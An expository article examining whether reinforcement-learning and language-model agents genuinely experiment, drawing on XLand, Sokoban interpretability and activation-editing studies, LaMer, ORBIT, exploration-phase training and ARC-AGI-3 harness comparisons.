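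After fine-tuning, the agent consistently led the player to the floor. It may have learned to find out how other players react, or only to walk to the right floor when it receives this goal. Replacing the player, which follows the agent, with one that runs away would distinguish these possibilities. An agent that had learned to investigate would notice the player fleeing and try driving it towards the floor.

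On the published results, reusable parts are enough to explain the fast fine-tuning.

### Finding information inside the network

Behavioural tests can only cover the situations a tester thinks of, so researchers also look inside the agent's network. XLand's agents are easier to inspect because they estimate reward separately for each option of a goal.

In one recorded trial, the goal had three options. The agent could see a black pyramid and an orange floor, and its estimate for the whole goal was closest to its estimate for the option of putting the pyramid on the floor. About 2.5 seconds in, it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for putting the pyramid near the sphere rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead. Stooke and colleagues see a hint of intentional decisions in this.

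The agent is free to choose any option within a goal, so it should never estimate the whole goal's value as lower than the best option's. Its estimates were consistent with this rule about 90% of the time, but training penalised the network for breaking it, so the figure is mostly evidence that the penalty worked.

Value estimates do not always explain what an agent does. In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest estimates at the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. Yet when the wall was passable, the agent went through it and away from the place with the highest estimate. XLand's network is built to use its option estimates, so its estimates and behaviour are probably more closely connected, but that still needs checking.

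Stooke and colleagues also tested what information the network contains. They recorded its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) over 30,000 trials and grouped similar activations into clusters. Then they tried to tell from the cluster alone whether some fact was true at that moment, such as whether the agent was holding an object. This is called decoding. They counted a fact as present if the balanced accuracy was at least 0.8, where

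$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{true cases identified}}{\text{all true cases}} + \frac{\text{false cases identified}}{\text{all false cases}}\right).$$

Answering "no" every time scores only 0.5, however rare the fact is.

Information about whether the agent was in a rewarding state passed this threshold, even though the agent never receives its reward as an input. Information about the truth of all the statements in the goal did not pass it. Those statements include ones in options the agent might not be pursuing. The team concludes that the agent has a good but focused understanding of its surroundings.

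A decoder with a balanced accuracy of 0.8 can still make many errors. Suppose the agent is in a rewarding state 10% of the time, and the decoder correctly identifies 80% of rewarding states and 80% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, it will correctly label 80 of the 100 rewarding ones and wrongly label 180 of the 900 others as rewarding, so fewer than a third of the moments it labels as rewarding are correct.

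The more basic limitation is that decoding shows that information is present, not that the agent uses it, since later steps in the network may ignore it. In XLand's network, for example, the part that processes the goal clearly represents how many options there are, but this information doesn't reach the part that combines the goal with what the agent has seen. The network was also trained to predict which statements were true, so it isn't surprising that a decoder can tell whether the goal is met.

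The three-cube episode best illustrates experimentation, but it also gives a reason for caution. Stooke and colleagues describe a pattern of internal activity that appears when the agent is in what they call a "content" state, as it was after reaching the pyramid by its improvised ramp. When the agent got the three cubes into the right arrangement, it stopped moving them, but its internal state and value estimate were "still clearly not content". The agent may have recognised success in a way this measure misses, or it may have stopped for another reason.

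Maps that highlight the important parts of an image can mislead in the same way. Blüml and colleagues note that, for Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, these maps highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

### Changing an agent's plan from the inside

Studies of agents that play Sokoban have gone beyond decoding by changing the information inside the network and observing what the agent does. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents are model-free, meaning that nobody gave them a simulator for predicting the results of their moves.

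Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such an agent plans. They first trained probes, which are simple decoders, to predict from the network's activations the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent would do.

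The predicted moves formed paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

Finally, they altered the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added numbers to the activations to mark the squares on the short route as never to be used and to point the agent towards the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer of the network they altered, this worked in 90% to 99% of levels when the agent had two routes, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. When a box had two routes, it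 worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. The results of the random changes varied widely between attempts.

The agent still solved the puzzle, which matters because damaging a network can easily change its behaviour but is unlikely to make the agent carry out a different plan competently.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder version of this test on difficult standard levels. They compared how well several probes predicted a piece of information with how often changing that information changed the agent's next action as intended. The prediction score in the table is lowered by both misses and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

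| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Changes that had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe could predict fairly well which box would move next, but changing that information hardly ever affected the agent. Decoding alone would have made it look like part of the agent's plan. This doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information, because the researchers changed only one square at a time and the rest of the network still held the original plan. Changing the box directions worked more often, in 82.5% of cases, when any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level counted as a success.

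### An equivalent test for experimentation

To test experimentation in this way, a researcher would need to locate and change the agent's internal representation of what it has not yet found out. The room with four objects is simple enough to show how this could work. There are six possible pairs, and a stand lights up for an object from the right pair.

1. Train a probe to predict, from the agent's memory, which pairs it can rule out. Compare the probe with one trained on an untrained network, since even a random network can preserve much of what it has seen.
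2. Take an agent that has just entered the room and change its memory to record that the black cube plays no part. If the agent uses this record, its first attempt should leave out the black cube. Without the change, half of its first attempts would include it.
3. Change the memory to record which pair is right. The stand now has nothing to tell the agent, so it should go straight to that pair. Then erase the record, and see whether the agent returns to the stand.

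The second step tests only whether the agent uses evidence, while the third tests whether it seeks evidence because it doesn't already have it, which experimentation in the strict sense requires. An agent with a fixed habit of visiting the stand would go there regardless of what was in its memory.

The researcher has to change one belief in the agent's memory and check that the agent still moves about competently. Random changes of the same size provide a further control. Replacing the whole memory would be too crude because, with fixed weights, the memory holds everything the agent has learned in the episode, so its behaviour would almost certainly change.

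Part of this already works for prediction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes "belief patching" in a transformer that predicts sequences produced by interacting agents. Belief patching replaces the transformer's internal representation of beliefs with one from a different sequence. Its predictions then fit the other sequence almost as well as its normal predictions fit the real one. But this transformer only predicts, so the experiment can't show whether an agent's beliefs affect its search for information.

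*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) comes closest to testing experimentation itself. It strengthened or weakened a language model's representations of uncertainty and empowerment (roughly, how many new possibilities an action opens up) during an open-ended exploration task. Most settings made the model perform worse, and none clearly improved it. This suggests that the altered activations matter for performance, but they might simply help the model keep track of the task so far. A specific change in what the model chose to try would be convincing.

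A lack of effect is equally hard to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers took activations from runs in which the agent or its goal was in a different position and copied them into a language model. The model's next action did not change in any of 456 attempts. They altered only one layer at a time, so the model may have recovered the correct position from the other layers.

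### Can a general behaviour be made of narrow parts?

The most detailed study of the Sokoban agent suggests that an agent can have both a general behaviour and a collection of narrow skills, which have so far been treated as rival explanations.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network builds its plan. Some of the network's internal maps of the board, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. A high value on a square means a box or the agent will move that way from there. Small sets of weights then extend each path, usually onto the next square in the same direction. Other weights turn paths around corners, and walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and remove it. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

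Each of these parts is very narrow. A set of weights that extends a path to the right, for example, contains no information about the level as a whole. But together the parts let the agent find routes through levels it has never seen and abandon routes that don't work.

The researchers also showed that the agent depends on the path channels. When they repeatedly erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

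The earlier study found no sign that the network compares several complete plans and chooses the best, though its researchers had low confidence in this conclusion. The later study explains how planning can work without such a comparison, since the paths compete piece by piece. Experimentation might likewise come from several simpler parts, with no single part that calculates how informative an action would be. For example, one part could detect failure, another could keep the agent from repeating the failed action, and a third could direct the agent to objects it hasn't tried.

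The question is therefore whether an agent uses the same parts across different tasks. Each of the catalogue agent's routines opens one room, while the Sokoban agent uses the same path-extending weights on every square of every level. A tester could disable the parts that an agent needs to search among switches, then see whether it can still search among floor plates. If it can't, the two tasks share a mechanism. If it can, the agent probably has separate routines for them. The tester would also have to check that the agent can still press a switch when it already knows which one to press, because otherwise the damage may have affected movement rather than search.

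Shared parts still have limits. The Sokoban agent trained on 10 by 10 boards. In the 2024 study, researchers replaced its output stage so that it could handle larger boards, and it then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, no matter how much computing time it had. In the 2025 study, strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, so at least some of its difficulty on large boards came from paths fading out over long distances. The agent's parts also respond only to boxes, targets and walls, so they give no reason to expect planning in any other game.

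XLand's ramp-building has a similar limit. The agent that reached a raised floor by freezing a slab failed on tasks that needed several ramps, one after another. An agent with a reusable method for making ramps should sometimes have succeeded. The longer tasks also left more room for mistakes, but the failure is consistent with the slab having landed in a useful position by luck in the successful episode.

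## Judging agents built on language models

A language model learns to predict a huge amount of text before it becomes an agent, including lab reports, repair manuals, game guides and forum posts by people trying to work out why something failed. If a tester describes the four-object room to such a model in words, the model may well put an object on the stand first just because people in its training text check things before they act. It may have had this habit before reinforcement learning began, whereas an XLand agent could have learned it only from its training tasks.

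The habit could also come from the prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with the task. In one study below, the prompt includes instructions to try different actions and to trust observations over expectations. Or the habit could come from the harness, the software that connects the model to the environment and determines how much of its history the model receives. A harness that lists every failed action would probably reduce repeated failures in almost any model.

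Held-out tasks are also a problem. Researchers can exclude a well-known game from the reinforcement learning, but the text the model was trained on almost certainly included the game's rules and some good strategies for it.

### The model before reinforcement learning

The first control is to run the model from before reinforcement learning with the same prompt, tools, harness and number of trials. If it explores just as well, reinforcement learning did not create the behaviour. If the harness also changes, a difference in exploration could come from the harness or the training.

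A few years ago, this control would probably have explored badly. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy and others, 2024) for the finding that language models do not explore robustly without substantial help. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups Krishnamurthy's paper with other studies of bandit problems, which resemble the two levers, and describes the exploration in them as often brittle or inconsistent unless the model had special training. Tajwar and others tried such training in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), using recorded interactions from many environments. Lin and colleagues report that the resulting model still solved only 2% of games of Mastermind, in which the player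 has to work out a hidden sequence.

"Before reinforcement learning" can refer to more than one version of a model, because developers often first train the model to imitate recorded behaviour. For example, in *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion weights, on the same 50,000 recorded command-line sessions. One copy learned to imitate only the commands, while the other also learned to predict the computer's replies. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning.

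On 89 command-line tasks, the original model succeeded in 1.2% of single tries. Two copies of the model scored 4.5% and 4.4% after imitation. After reinforcement learning, the first scored 5.6% and the second 7.2%, each with a standard error of 0.4 points. Comparing the second copy only with the original model would attribute the whole 6-point rise to reinforcement learning, although more than half of it came from imitation. The copies also differed after imitation in a way that their scores did not show but that affected how much reinforcement learning improved them. A tester therefore needs the version from immediately before reinforcement learning as well as the original model.

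### Three linked trials

Jiang and colleagues applied meta-reinforcement learning to language models with a method they call LaMer. The agent gets up to three trials at a task. After a failed trial, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a new plan, then starts again from the same initial state with its earlier moves and reflections in its context. (The paper uses the words trial and episode the other way round.) Training counts later success towards earlier actions, with a discount of 0.6 per trial, so the return from the start is

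$$G = g_1 + 0.6\,g_2 + 0.36\,g_3,$$

where $g_n$ is the return from trial $n$.

For comparison, the team trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning on single trials. This version generated 24 separate trials for each task, and LaMer generated the same number in eight groups of three. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the trials within a group have to run one after another.

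The tasks included Sokoban, MineSweeper and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. In MineSweeper, the agent must open every safe cell on a 6 by 6 board with three hidden mines, using numbers that show how many mines are next to each opened cell. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version of Qwen3-4B solved on the first trial and within three trials. The ordinary method is the strongest of the four the team tested.

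| Version | Sokoban, first / three | MineSweeper, first / three | Webshop, first / three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, with reflections | 6.4 / 12.1 | 5.5 / 9.8 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.6 / 44.1 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 73.4 / 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 / 55.9 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

Within three trials, LaMer outperforms ordinary training by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The first row, which is close to the control described above, shows that writing reflections helped the model little before training.

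The ordinary agent in the table had no access to its earlier trials, so it differed from LaMer in its harness as well as its training. Jiang and colleagues also ran the ordinary agent with the same kind of memory as LaMer. This reduced LaMer's lead to 8.0 points on Sokoban and 14.0 on MineSweeper, but raised it to 15.1 on Webshop, where the memory made the ordinary agent slightly worse. These leads are better estimates of the effect of the linked training, though an agent that never trained with such a memory may not use it well.

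LaMer does worse than the ordinary agent on the first trial of MineSweeper, which could be the price of exploring. If a win counts as 1, LaMer's results are worth

$$0.441 + 0.6 \times 0.223 + 0.36 \times 0.080 \approx 0.60$$

under its training discount, where 0.223 and 0.080 are the shares of boards it first solved on the second and third trials. The same sum for the ordinary agent comes to 0.54. Training therefore had a reason to accept a weaker first trial. But these numbers would look the same if LaMer were simply a slightly worse player that learned from its failures, without ever choosing a move for what it would reveal.

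The rules of the games make this a real possibility. The mines stay in the same places from trial to trial, so an agent that steps on one learns its location even if it wasn't trying to experiment. In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, and the prompt includes the rules and a warning against pushing boxes into corners. A second trial can help it find a better plan, but the level has no hidden facts for an experiment to reveal.

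### Variation or learning?

As evidence that LaMer explores, Jiang and colleagues report that its sequences of moves vary more than the ordinary agent's. They ran each agent many times on the same task and calculated the entropy of the sequences, which is high when the agent rarely repeats one. The model's sequences varied most before reinforcement learning and least after ordinary training, with LaMer's in between. Entropy here measures undirected variation, the weakest of the four grades of experimentation, and such variation alone might explain part of LaMer's improvement over three trials.

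The ordinary agent's scores suggest how much variation could contribute. It solved 41.6% of Sokoban levels on the first trial. If every level had been equally hard for it and its trials had been independent, it would have solved

$$1 - (1 - 0.416)^3 \approx 80\%$$

within three. It solved 44.1%, so it must have failed mostly on the same levels each time. An agent that merely did something different on those levels might well have solved more of them.

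Erasing LaMer's memory between trials would show whether it improves by remembering earlier trials or by varying its attempts. LaMer solves about 74% of MineSweeper boards within three trials, compared with the ordinary agent's 55%. If it still solved about 74% without the memory, the improvement would come from variation, whereas a fall towards 55% would point to what it remembered. The published ablations change what the memory contains, but none removes it.

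Those ablations do show that the contents of the memory affect performance. On Sokoban, agents with only their reflections in memory solved 56.4% of levels within three trials, while agents with only a record of their earlier moves solved 34.8%, fewer than the ordinary agent. So linking trials in training was not enough by itself to improve on ordinary training in that game.

The reflections may not reliably explain why the agent does better. In a MineSweeper example from the paper, the agent recommends a cell because it is not next to any opened cell, then says that it is next to an opened cell showing a 2. Training reinforces reflections that lead to success on the next trial, even if their reasoning is unsound.

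Results with other models and settings are less clear. With Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, LaMer solved 20.3% of Sokoban levels within three trials, compared with 6.3% for ordinary training. But it already led by 17.6% to 5.9% on the first trial, when its memory was empty, so most of that lead cannot come from adapting between trials.

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested LaMer against their own method, again with Qwen3-4B. LaMer scored lower than ordinary training on Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and Webshop (70.3% against 79.7%). Yang, Xu and colleagues had an interest in beating LaMer, and they let the model reason at length before acting, which Jiang and colleagues had switched off. LaMer's advantage may shrink when the model can already reason through a move, but the original gains aren't settled until someone has varied that setting alone.

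MAGE itself rewards each trial by how much it improves on the one before. If $R_n$ is the score on trial $n$, the rewards for three trials add up to

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3,$$

leaving discounting aside. Only the last trial affects the total, so the agent loses nothing by using the first two to find things out. On Sokoban it started at 40.6% and reached 77.3%. Such a result says more about what agents do when exploration is free than about whether they will pay for information.

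### How new are the new games?

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer outside its training tasks in two ways. First, they added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper. At the hardest settings, LaMer still outperformed ordinary training by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. The extra boxes and mines make the games harder, but an agent can still play them with the same methods.

The second test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent trained on four kinds of chore, including heating an object and putting it somewhere. It then had to do two other kinds: cooling an object and putting it somewhere, and moving two objects instead of one.

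| Version | Cool and place | Move two objects |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 81.0% | 50.2% |

These are large differences, but the new chores are very close to the old ones. Cooling a mug differs from heating one mainly in using the fridge instead of the microwave, and any language model has already learned from its original training that fridges cool things.

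Lin and colleagues went further by testing on different games from those used in training. Their method, ORBIT, also trains the model over three linked trials, but without written reflections. The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Blackjack and Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word and learns which letters are right. The test games were Mastermind and a maze in which the agent sees only the squares next to it. The table gives success on the third trial for Qwen3-8B.

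| Version | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The reinforcement learning never used these environments, but Mastermind is much like Wordle, which both agents had trained on. In each game, the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. This resemblance can't by itself explain ORBIT's success, because the ordinary agent got worse at Mastermind. Unlike the ordinary agent, ORBIT had learned to carry clues over from one trial to the next, which matters a great deal when each trial allows only three guesses. That ability transferred to an unfamiliar game, which is the best evidence in these studies that training can produce something useful beyond its own tasks.

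The evidence that ORBIT chooses its guesses for what they will reveal is weaker. When an agent failed its first trial, Lin and colleagues counted the new states it visited on its second. The average was 1.64 before reinforcement learning, 4.11 after ordinary training and 4.69 for ORBIT. Ordinary training never rewarded an agent for preparing for a later trial, yet it produced an increase about four fifths as large as ORBIT's. The averages also cover different tasks, because each agent's average includes only the tasks it failed on the first trial.

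In an example from the maze, the agent writes that it went up from this square last time and failed, so it will go right. A tester could check whether the record guides this choice by editing it to show that the agent went right and failed. If the record does guide the choice, the agent should now go up. Editing the record is much easier than changing the activations of a Sokoban agent, because a language model's memory of earlier trials is ordinary text. The tester can delete a result, reverse it or replace it with another agent's without changing anything else.

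Lin and colleagues also report that a larger version, with 14 billion weights, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two test games. But to compare model sizes, they picked the saved version of each model that did best on the third trial of those same games. This tends to make the results look better than they would on a game that wasn't used to choose the saved versions.

A stronger test would change a familiar game so that the usual strategy fails. For example, the feedback in Mastermind could follow one of several rules, and the agent would not be told which. A model that relies on what it has read would misinterpret the feedback, while one that experiments could use a guess to find out the rule.

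### A free exploration phase

An agent's success on later trials depends on its skill, its luck and the variety of its moves as well as on what it has found out. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, isolate the last of these by giving an agent time in the environment before it receives a task. At the end of this phase, the agent writes a summary of its findings, which the harness adds to the prompt when the task arrives. The measure is

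$$\text{exploration gain} = \text{success with the phase} - \text{success without it}.$$

This is useful because it compares each agent with itself. Existing skill raises both terms equally, so the agent gets no credit for it. To score well, an agent has to find and use something that helps with a task it does not yet know.

The team trained two models in three ways and tested them in three environments: ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and a text game about crafting objects. The first kind of training rewarded only completed tasks. The second rewarded only exploration, measured as the share of a list of places, objects and possible actions that the agent discovered. The third alternated between the two. The table gives average success over the three environments, first without the exploration phase and then with it.

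| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, without / with | Qwen3-4B, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% / 24.2% | 23.4% / 21.2% |
| Task reward only | 68.4% / 67.4% | 73.9% / 73.5% |
| Exploration reward only | 39.0% / 43.1% | 48.7% / 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% / 73.1% | 77.2% / 79.5% |

Agents trained only for task reward were far more successful than agents trained only to explore, but the agents trained for reward did not benefit from the extra phase. A tester who measured only success would have missed this.

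The gains are small. For one model in ALFWorld, Ye and colleagues report spreads of about 1 to 2.4 points around each score, and the exploration phase added 2.2 points after training on both rewards, or about six of the 274 test tasks. The direction of the gains is more convincing than their size. In the main results, the gain after training on both rewards was positive in all 12 combinations of model, environment and exploration training, compared with only one of six after training on task reward alone. But when the team varied the mixture of rewards, the exploration phase lowered the score by 6.3 points for one mixture and raised it for the mixtures on either side. Differences between training runs may therefore be larger than the reported spreads suggest.

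An agent may fail to gain from exploring because it finds nothing useful, because it cannot use what it finds, or because it already solves nearly everything. To separate the first two, the team had different models explore and gave all their summaries to the same untrained Qwen3-4B. Summaries from the task-trained version of Qwen3-4B lowered the untrained model's success by 0.8 points on average. Summaries from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had discovered 89.5% of the listed items, raised it by 8.6 points. So there was useful information to find, and the small model could use it once another model had found it.

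Opus 4.5 may explore so well because of the text it learned from, its size or some exploration training at Anthropic. The experiment compares finished models, so it cannot separate these explanations.

The task-trained agents may also have misunderstood what the exploration phase was for. In one example, such an agent answered "done" after a single step, apparently because it had no goal to pursue. It could still investigate when a task requires it. The agents with exploration training had practised with this kind of instruction. Repeating the test with several wordings of the instruction would show how much of the difference between the two groups depends on that practice.

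Some evidence comes from how agents behave during tasks, without an exploration phase. In failed runs, agents trained on task reward alone repeated actions at a rate of 63.4%, compared with 24.9% for agents trained on both rewards. The rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. In one failed run, an agent standing away from the fridge tried to cool a mug with it five times in a row, and each time it received a message that nothing happened. Failed runs are not a fair sample of an agent's behaviour, but an agent that repeats a useless action is not even doing trial and error well.

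The main example that Ye and colleagues give doesn't support their description of the behaviour of exploration-trained agents as "hypothesis-driven", a term DeepMind's team also used for AdA. The agent visits one piece of furniture after another, picks things up, puts them back and opens the drawers, and discovers 87% of the listed items in 49 steps. A fixed sweep of the room would do the same. Training also rewarded the agent for the share of items it discovered, so it would be expected to search for them.

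More exploration isn't always better, either, so an agent with a well-judged habit of experimenting should know when to stop. When both kinds of trained agent had only ten steps to explore, their summaries made the model that received them less successful. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) found something similar on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone. When they encouraged agents to explore whether or not exploration was needed, LaMer-trained models of three sizes lost between 3.3 and 4.9 points.

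Hua and colleagues instead reward exploration according to how much it should help. A second network estimates how useful the agent's memory is, and the reward is the larger of its estimate for the present memory and its discounted estimate for the memory with the newly observed state added. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, the second estimate is multiplied by $\gamma^2 = 0.81$. If the present memory is rated 0.7, the new observation must therefore raise the rating above about 0.86 to increase the reward. This comes closer to rewarding useful information than counting discovered objects does, but claims about the resulting behaviour should mention that the designers rewarded it directly.

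### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, has no free exploration phase, because every action counts against the score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the calculation. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the standard. If that person needs $h$ actions for a level and the system needs $a$, the system scores

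$$\min\left(1, \left(\tfrac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

for the level, with more weight on later levels. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

Both extra actions and unsolved levels lower the total. A system could score 62.7% by solving every level with about 26% more actions than the standard, or by matching the standard on levels worth 62.7% of the total and failing the rest. The first system has learned how every game works, while the second may be unable to make progress in a third of them, so a tester needs the results for each level to tell them apart.

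Scores rose quickly in 2026. When the benchmark appeared in March, the best score was 0.37%, and the ARC Prize Foundation's revised paper later reported 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in September. EconoTimes (2026) was still giving these figures at the end of October in a report on the two test setups.

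| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% (revised) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model with different memories. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, with which it scored 99.9%, preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. This gives Astra much fuller access to what it has already done and thought. The Standard score is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter score may be more relevant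 for predicting what people will see when they use Astra through OpenAI's own service.

OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost its reasoning after each action in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard, while Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with that harness, compared with an official score of 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold increase, not the threefold one in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may not come from the same games or settings.

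Like the memory controls for AdA, these comparisons change the model's access to the past while keeping its weights the same. They suggest that much of the earlier failure came from lost information.

It is less clear which part of the harness matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. If that setting leaves little reasoning to preserve, the main benefit probably comes from keeping the record of actions and results. Switching on the two features separately would test this.

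A harness can also contain knowledge of its own. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had done the exploring, and the model followed their strategy. Chollet similarly accepts general settings that are open to all users, but rejects anything made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

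Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with Strands' agent harness, compared with the model's official 30.16%. The interpretation of this self-reported result depends on what the harness does. If it only manages memory, the result suggests that Opus 5 could explore far better than its official score indicated. If it includes anything made for these games, some of the credit belongs to the harness's designers.

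### Does a high score show experimentation?

A system that scores well on ARC-AGI-3 has somehow found out what to do in a game that came without instructions. But a system that already knows similar games has an advantage. A player who recognises a game as a kind of Sokoban can start solving it at once, and will score higher than one who carefully tests what each button does.

Something like this may have happened with Opus 5. As The Decoder notes, it was developed when ARC-AGI-3 and its format were already public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, though this does not show that it did. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in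 another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Stating the rules before the first move is impressive, but it is not experimentation, because the model had not yet observed the result of any action. As Ning says, we would also expect this from training on similar games. One or two games are too few to show that such training explains the overall result, and ARC Prize attributes the improvement to stronger reasoning that supports exploration and planning.

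ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra also wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Such compact rules would be very useful for testing rival hypotheses, because they make it easy to see where two explanations disagree. Astra's notes and score are not enough to tell whether it used the rules this way. That would require examining the actions it chose before it settled on a rule.

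Outsiders generally can't run Astra or Opus 5 as they were before reinforcement learning, so the usual first control is hard to apply. They could still test the behaviour by building pairs of games that look alike and share all their rules but one, so that the familiar guess is right in the first game and wrong in the second. A system that relies on recognition should do well in the first game and keep applying the wrong rule in the second. A system that experiments should need only a few more actions in the second game than in the first, and it should take them where the two sets of rules lead to different results.

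Recordings could provide some of the same evidence without new games. ARC Prize has published replays of Opus 5, and a researcher could measure how much information each action gained, as Samiei and colleagues did. The best moves to measure would be the opening ones in each game, before the system knows enough to win. If the system gains no more information from those moves than a player who tries each button in turn, its efficiency must come from something other than better experimentation.
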